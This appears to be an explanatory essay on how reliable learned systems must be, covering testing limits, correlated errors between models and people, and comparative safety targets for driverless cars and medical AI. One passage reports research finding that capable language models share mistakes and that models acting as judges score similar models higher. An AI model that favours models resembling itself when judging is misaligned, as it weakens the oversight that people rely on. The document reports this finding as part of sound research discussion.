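Some systems have to be far more reliable than cars. In aviation, designers commonly aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can confirm such a rate. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at the same time would still take about 342 years.

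Butler and Finelli concluded that reliability growth models also need impractical amounts of testing. These models predict future failures from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs.

In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that someone begins with no particular view about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. On a standard way of representing that ignorance,

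probability of a further s hours without failure = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. A failure-free record therefore supports predictions only over periods much shorter than the record. Anyone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must have been almost sure of it beforehand.

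Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence could help, such as the quality of the engineering or experience with similar products, but judged that all of it combined would still leave a large gap. A formal proof avoids the need for so many trials, but only for properties that someone can state exactly.

Both papers concern hand-written software, but their calculations depend only on counting failures, so they also apply to learned systems and to people. For example, nobody could show by testing that a pilot makes fewer than one fatal mistake in a billion hours.

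Combining several systems would solve the problem only if their failures were independent. In that case, two systems that each fail in one hour out of 10,000 would both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, and testing each one alone would take about 30,000 hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that independence could not be established at such low rates. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

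### Whether machines and people fail on the same cases

Two systems with the same error rate may be wrong about the same cases or about entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two systems agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong, and expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. With independent errors, both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so expected agreement is 82%. If both are actually wrong in 5% of cases, then both are right in 85%, and they agree in 90%. κ is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

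This difference matters when one system checks the other. If their errors are independent, the second system correctly handles nine out of ten cases that the first gets wrong. If κ is 0.44, it correctly handles only half of them, although its overall accuracy is the same.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann asked people and convolutional networks to classify the same pictures. Networks with different architectures made errors on very similar sets of pictures, but the overlap between the networks' errors and people's was little more than chance would produce. A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), by Geirhos and colleagues, found that the best networks recognised most kinds of distorted picture better than people did, but still made different errors from people. In many cases, training on much larger collections of pictures brought a network's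 errors closer to those of people.

A system can therefore make fewer errors than people and still fail on cases that people find easy. Replacing a person with a machine may introduce new kinds of mistake even if it lowers the total. Combining the two is useful because each can correct many of the other's errors. The MASAI trial does not show whether this is why AI support helped, because it did not test the AI system alone.

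Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

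*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Agreement between several leading models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it appears. For example, all four chat assistants in the original car-wash post gave the same wrong answer.

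## Setting the target below human or incumbent error rates

Even if a learned system can't be perfect, its makers can aim for fewer errors than the person, procedure or machine that does the task now (the incumbent). Suppose a hospital's current procedure gets 4% of cases wrong and a new system would get 2% wrong. If the hospital rejects the new system for being imperfect, it accepts 200 extra errors in every 10,000 cases.

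This argument does not depend on proving that errors are inevitable. Even if a perfect system were certain to arrive in ten years, patients would need diagnoses before then. But the target is too lenient for tasks where a lookup table or a sound checker already brings error to zero. A calculator that made fewer mistakes than an accountant, but still made some, would not be good enough.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

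*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, makes the best-known case for the comparative target. It compares a policy of allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves modelled for the United States.

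| | Early sale | Late sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before they go on sale |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting did not save more lives in the long run under any of the conditions that Kalra and Groves tried. At best it saved about as many, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

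Very little of the benefit comes from the initial 10% improvement in safety. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that are 10% safer and cover 1% of all miles would prevent about 37 deaths a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would prevent about 26,600. If the cars in the early scenario never improved, they would save about 120,000 lives, roughly a ninth as many as with improvement and far fewer than in the late scenario.

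The argument therefore depends on how cars improve. Kalra and Groves expected them to improve mainly by driving more miles, so selling them early would speed up progress. They thought waiting would do little harm only if cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Yet Waymo's cars now have 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same areas, after covering less than a ten-thousandth of the distance that Americans drive in a year. This suggests that a limited service in a few cities can provide much of the learning, although a small fleet also saves few lives. Because Waymo needed public roads to improve, its record does not support keeping cars off the road until they are nearly perfect.

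Medical Xpress (2017) quoted Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who called the analysis "deeply speculative" because nobody had agreed on how to measure the cars' safety or compare it with people's. Kalra was also more cautious than the model's results alone would justify, because a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry. Kalra thought the right moment was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and stated that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the research.

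### Which human

"Safer than a human driver" could refer to very different drivers. The average crash rate includes crashes by drunk drivers, so a car that matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021, *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*).

Goodall estimated how much safer than average a model driver is, meaning one who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. The data came from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers in their own cars over three years. Analysts classified the drivers' behaviour in 905 crashes and in about 20,000 randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. Model driving made up about 18.7% of the ordinary moments but 12.3% of the crashes, so its crash rate was about a third below average.

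Almost all of that difference came from attention. Attentive drivers crashed about as rarely as model drivers, while excluding drunk drivers lowered the average by only 0.5%. These figures include minor bumps that caused no damage, and alcohol may well matter more in fatal crashes. Drivers with a child in the rear seat crashed only half as often as model drivers.

British law uses a standard close to the model driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles under which driverless vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and should make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation published in June 2026, includes a draft of these principles. The Law Commissions had earlier considered two other standards, the average driver and a driver who never causes an accident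 through their own fault. The people they consulted all wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on nothing further.

The draft requires vehicles only to match careful and competent drivers. The government says that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that demanding one would delay the benefits. Some respondents thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

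The draft also contains no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. British fleets are still too small to produce statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road in the first place. The government would instead assess driving behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, with a benchmark driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.

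Testing behaviour is practical, but it assumes that behaviour in the test will carry over to other roads, which is a safer assumption for people than for learned systems. A person who anticipates hazards during a driving test will probably do so elsewhere, but a learned system might pass the same test using a shortcut that works only on roads like those in the test. The Act partly guards against this by requiring the government to monitor the vehicles after approval and report on them every year.

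### Four official comparisons

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) chose a less demanding comparison. Its rules allow automated vehicles to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition it calls a "positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road. The commission does not specify which human drivers to use for the comparison or how large the reduction in harm must be.

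International rules are closer to the British draft. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that a vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform on the road. The rules for approving vehicles are not yet final. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the rules will fail if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

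The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares most medical devices that use AI with other devices rather than with people. Under its test of substantial equivalence, a manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective. It can use different technology only if the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

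| Standard | Comparison | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | Human driving in general | Less harm overall |
| British draft, 2026 | Careful and competent drivers | Equivalent driving behaviour |
| UN rules, 2026 | Competent and careful drivers | At least equivalent safety and no unreasonable risk |
| US substantial equivalence | A similar device already on sale | Equal safety and effectiveness |

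Comparing a new device with its predicate is convenient because a manufacturer can run both on the same cases. But a poor device can pass if its predicate was equally poor. Standards can also slip, because a new device can become the predicate for a later one, and a small study may not detect a slight decline. If each of five successive devices made 10% more errors than the one before, the last would make 61% more errors than the original predicate. A regulator could prevent this by also comparing each new device with the best one available.

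### A person, a team or older software

The incumbent is often a team whose members check one another. Suppose that two doctors each get 4% of cases wrong and that their errors are independent. Both are then wrong in 0.16% of cases (0.04 × 0.04). A model with a 2% error rate is better than either doctor alone, but consulting it twice adds nothing if it gives the same answer each time. It is still wrong in 2% of cases, 12.5 times as often as both doctors are wrong on the same case.

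The figure of 0.16% understates the doctors' combined error rate, because they disagree in another 7.68% of cases and someone has to decide those. If a third independent doctor with the same error rate decides them, the team gets about 0.47% of cases wrong, which is still less than a quarter of the model's error rate.

Real doctors' errors are not fully independent, since some cases are hard for everyone. If the second doctor repeated half of the first doctor's mistakes, they would both be wrong on the same 2% of cases, which equals the model's error rate. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its doctors make the same mistakes before it can tell whether the model beats the pair.

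Replacing only one of the doctors may be the best choice. If the model's errors are independent of the remaining doctor's, both are wrong in 0.08% of cases. A second language model would probably catch fewer of the first model's errors than the doctor would, because leading models often make the same mistakes.

Older software can also be part of the incumbent. Rules-based programs have helped interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for decades, as Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mention in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. Where doctors already use such a program, comparing a new model with unaided doctors would overstate the improvement.

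In some places there is no incumbent, because patients cannot see a doctor. Arvidsson and colleagues point out that even a modestly accurate system can be valuable if it extends care to more people or reduces doctors' workload. Suppose 100 people have a disease, and doctors can detect it 96% of the time but have time to examine only 60 of them. The doctors would find about 58 cases. A system that detects only 90% of cases but examines everyone would find 90. The system would still have to avoid raising too many false alarms among healthy people, and it would be a poor replacement for doctors where patients can already see one.

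### Fewer errors but more severe ones

An overall error rate weights all mistakes equally. If a new system halves the error rate from 4% to 2%, but the share of errors that are severe rises from 5% to 20%, the rate of severe errors doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%.

| Per 10,000 cases | Incumbent | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 400 | 200 |
| Minor errors | 380 | 160 |
| Severe errors | 20 | 40 |

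Severe errors have doubled, from 0.2% to 0.4% of cases. Per 10,000 cases, the new system avoids 220 minor errors and adds 20 severe ones, so it does more harm overall if a severe error is more than 11 times as bad as a minor one. Someone has to judge whether it is, because error rates don't measure how bad each error is. If a minor error is an unnecessary repeat test and a severe one is a missed cancer, few people would choose the new system.

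Regulators can deal with this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. Goodall recommends evaluating crash rates this way, and doubts that fewer deaths would justify twice as many severely disabling injuries. Waymo's published record does well by this measure, since crashes causing serious injury or death have fallen even more than injury crashes overall.

### Who bears the remaining errors

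A system can also reduce total harm while shifting some of it from one group to another. Goodall gives the example of driverless cars that save 1,000 car occupants but kill 100 additional pedestrians. This is a net saving of 900 lives, but none of the benefit goes to pedestrians.

Buses are an example of this in ordinary transport. In the United States, bus passengers die about one nineteenth as often as people in cars for each mile a person travels. But a comparison that counted only passengers would miss that buses kill twice as many people outside the vehicle as cars do for each mile the vehicle travels. Buses carry more passengers and drive more slowly on busier streets, and per hour of driving, buses and cars kill people outside the vehicle at similar rates.

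The usual answer is to compare error rates for each group as well as overall. The British draft includes a principle against any "disproportionate increase" in risk to a group of road users, though this seems to permit a small increase. The German commission set a stricter condition. It thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims in unavoidable accidents might be justifiable if this reduced everyone's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people. Nobody can identify them beforehand, and vaccination was in their interest too when they received it. The comparison fails if one group can expect to be worse off from the start.

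Separate error limits for each group require much more evidence. When a group makes up only 5% of cases, data on it accumulate slowly, so a harmful difference in its error rate may go undetected for years.

A low error rate also does not settle who is responsible for the errors that remain. When a person drives into someone, there is a driver to question, punish or forgive. The German commission's rules shift this responsibility from drivers to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that make decisions about roads and laws. The commission compares this to liability for airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates incorrectly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce the risk. Victims may find that unsatisfying, because nobody may be to blame for a death that would not have happened under a human driver. Lawmakers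 could provide compensation without requiring proof of fault, but they have to arrange it separately from the safety target.

### Errors that an average hides

Machines also make errors that no competent person would make. The British government accepts that driverless cars will sometimes behave in ways that feel unfamiliar and may create new risks. An error rate already includes the results of such mistakes, and a death caused by one is no worse than any other death. But pedestrians and other drivers avoid many accidents by guessing what a driver will do next, which they cannot do with a car whose mistakes make no sense to them. The British draft therefore requires cars to be predictable as well as safe. The same mistake can also recur across a whole fleet, as Waymo's did in freeway construction zones.

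Hostile users are a more serious problem for the comparative target, because an error rate from ordinary use does not measure how often a system fails when somebody looks for inputs that cause mistakes. If a system errs on 2% of ordinary cases and an attacker finds one of them, the attacker can submit it repeatedly and succeed every time. The German commission considers automated driving justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not do enough harm to permanently destroy people's confidence in road transport. Attackers can deceive people too, so a fair comparison would give skilled attackers the same time and resources against both the new system and the incumbent. An attack that works on one copy of a widely used system may work on every copy, while an attacker usually has to start afresh with each person.

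Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose an incumbent system causes 10 deaths every year. Its replacement causes 5, but each year it also has a one in 1,000 chance of a failure that kills 100,000 people. The replacement's expected toll is 105 deaths a year, more than ten times the incumbent's. Yet there is a 99% chance that no such failure will occur in the first ten years, in which case the recorded death rate will be half the incumbent's.

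A better track record is therefore not enough if one failure could do more damage than years of small improvements could offset. Developers can limit how many copies run at once, introduce new versions gradually and keep the old system ready. Keeping the old system ready becomes harder with time. The German commission warned that people lose skills they no longer practise, from driving to performing surgery, and may eventually be unable to take over.

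### Tasks without a human baseline

Some learned systems do things people have never done, such as checking every transaction in a large payment network as it happens. Regulators might compare such a system with older software or with doing nothing. They can also set an absolute limit, as aviation does for catastrophic failures. The FDA has a separate De Novo route for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate, meaning no similar device already legally on the market. These alternatives require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that comparison with an incumbent partly avoids.

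Even when people perform the task, their error rate may not have been measured. Experts often supply the answers used to grade both people and machines. If three doctors vote on the right diagnosis, a model that correctly disagrees with all three will count as wrong. Its measured error rate can therefore never show that it is better than the doctors' joint judgement. Measuring that would require evidence independent of their opinion, such as a biopsy or the patient's later health.

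### A target that tightens

A fixed human benchmark becomes less useful as machines improve. If a new company's cars had 20% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates, they would pass the benchmark. But their injury crash rate would be more than four times Waymo's, so passengers who switched from Waymo would be less safe.

Human driving may also improve. The British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, from its 2022–2024 level. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a car that was only as safe as the 2022–2024 average would be almost three times as dangerous as the average car in 2035.

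The German commission says the long-term aim is to reduce harm until there is none, and would require manufacturers to keep improving their systems, including those already on the road where feasible and reasonable. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, likewise treats the UN rules as a starting point that needs refining as the technology matures.

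A target that always followed the best system could keep out every competitor of the leading company, including those whose cars would replace human drivers in towns the leader does not serve. Regulators could instead raise the minimum on a published schedule, so that manufacturers have time to meet it, and require a new system to match the driver or system it replaces. A company replacing human drivers would then have to meet a lower standard than one replacing Waymo.

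### How much safer the public wants machines to be

In surveys, most people want machines to be much safer than humans. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which Kalra and Groves's early scenario begins.

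One reason people demand very safe self-driving cars is that they overestimate their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Such answers cannot all be right, because if everyone drives as they do now, the number of accidents stays the same. Those who rated themselves more highly also demanded safer cars. The scale did not let people rate themselves below average, so Shariff and colleagues ran a second survey that used rankings instead. People's view of their own driving again helped predict the level of safety they required.

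Respondents were also less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human taxi driver, at least when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. Shariff and colleagues found these attitudes hard to change. They suggest that advocates of self-driving cars may put too much emphasis on safety.

Goodall describes a survey in which Liu and colleagues asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rate they would accept, with each person answering about either human-driven or driverless cars. The rate that half of each group accepted was 86% lower for driverless cars. Liu and colleagues concluded that driverless cars 75–80% safer than human drivers would be tolerable, and that those 99% safer would be broadly acceptable. The current US crash rates they gave respondents were only about a quarter of the real ones, which may have affected the answers.

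Nees surveyed 504 people on where a driverless car should rank among human drivers, and most wanted it in the top 5%. Goodall points out that this could be an impossible standard. Many people never crash, so a car that had to match the safest 1% might never be allowed a single crash.

Goodall's figures convert some of these targets into crashes of all kinds, including minor ones.

| Target | Reduction from the average driver | Crashes per million miles |
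|---|---|---|
| Average driver | – | 20.2 |
| Model driver | 33% | 13.5 |
| "Tolerable" to the public | 80% | 4.0 |
| "Broadly acceptable" to the public | 99% | 0.2 |

Attitudes to medical AI are similar. In 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues sent questionnaires to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, asking for the lowest accuracy they would accept relative to current human performance. Both groups wanted AI to be more accurate than people, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

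Developments Today's *High expectations, limited trust* reports that many members of the public wanted an AI assessing patients with chest pain to miss no cases, while physicians would accept a small number of misses. A system can avoid missing any case by raising the alarm for every patient, but hospitals would then have to examine many healthy people. A demand for zero missed cases is therefore incomplete unless people also say how many false alarms they would accept.

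People also judge a machine partly by the human they compare it with. In a British survey by King's College London, 58% trusted a doctor more than AI to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. This fell to 45% when the question described the doctor as at the end of a long, busy shift. If an approved AI system disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case and 7% would follow the AI. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians* (2026) reports that having a clinician present made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit, although accuracy mattered most.

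These surveys measure what people say about imagined choices, and respondents lose nothing by refusing. Someone who turns down a taxi that is 10% safer than average may end up with an average driver. But public opinion matters to the target, because pedestrians cannot choose which cars pass them, and a backlash could remove a safer system from the road. In workshops for the British government, people were more willing to accept the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it was higher than the standard of average driving. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is far larger than that standard would probably require. It is also slightly larger than the reduction that Liu and colleagues call tolerable, though their survey asked about deaths.
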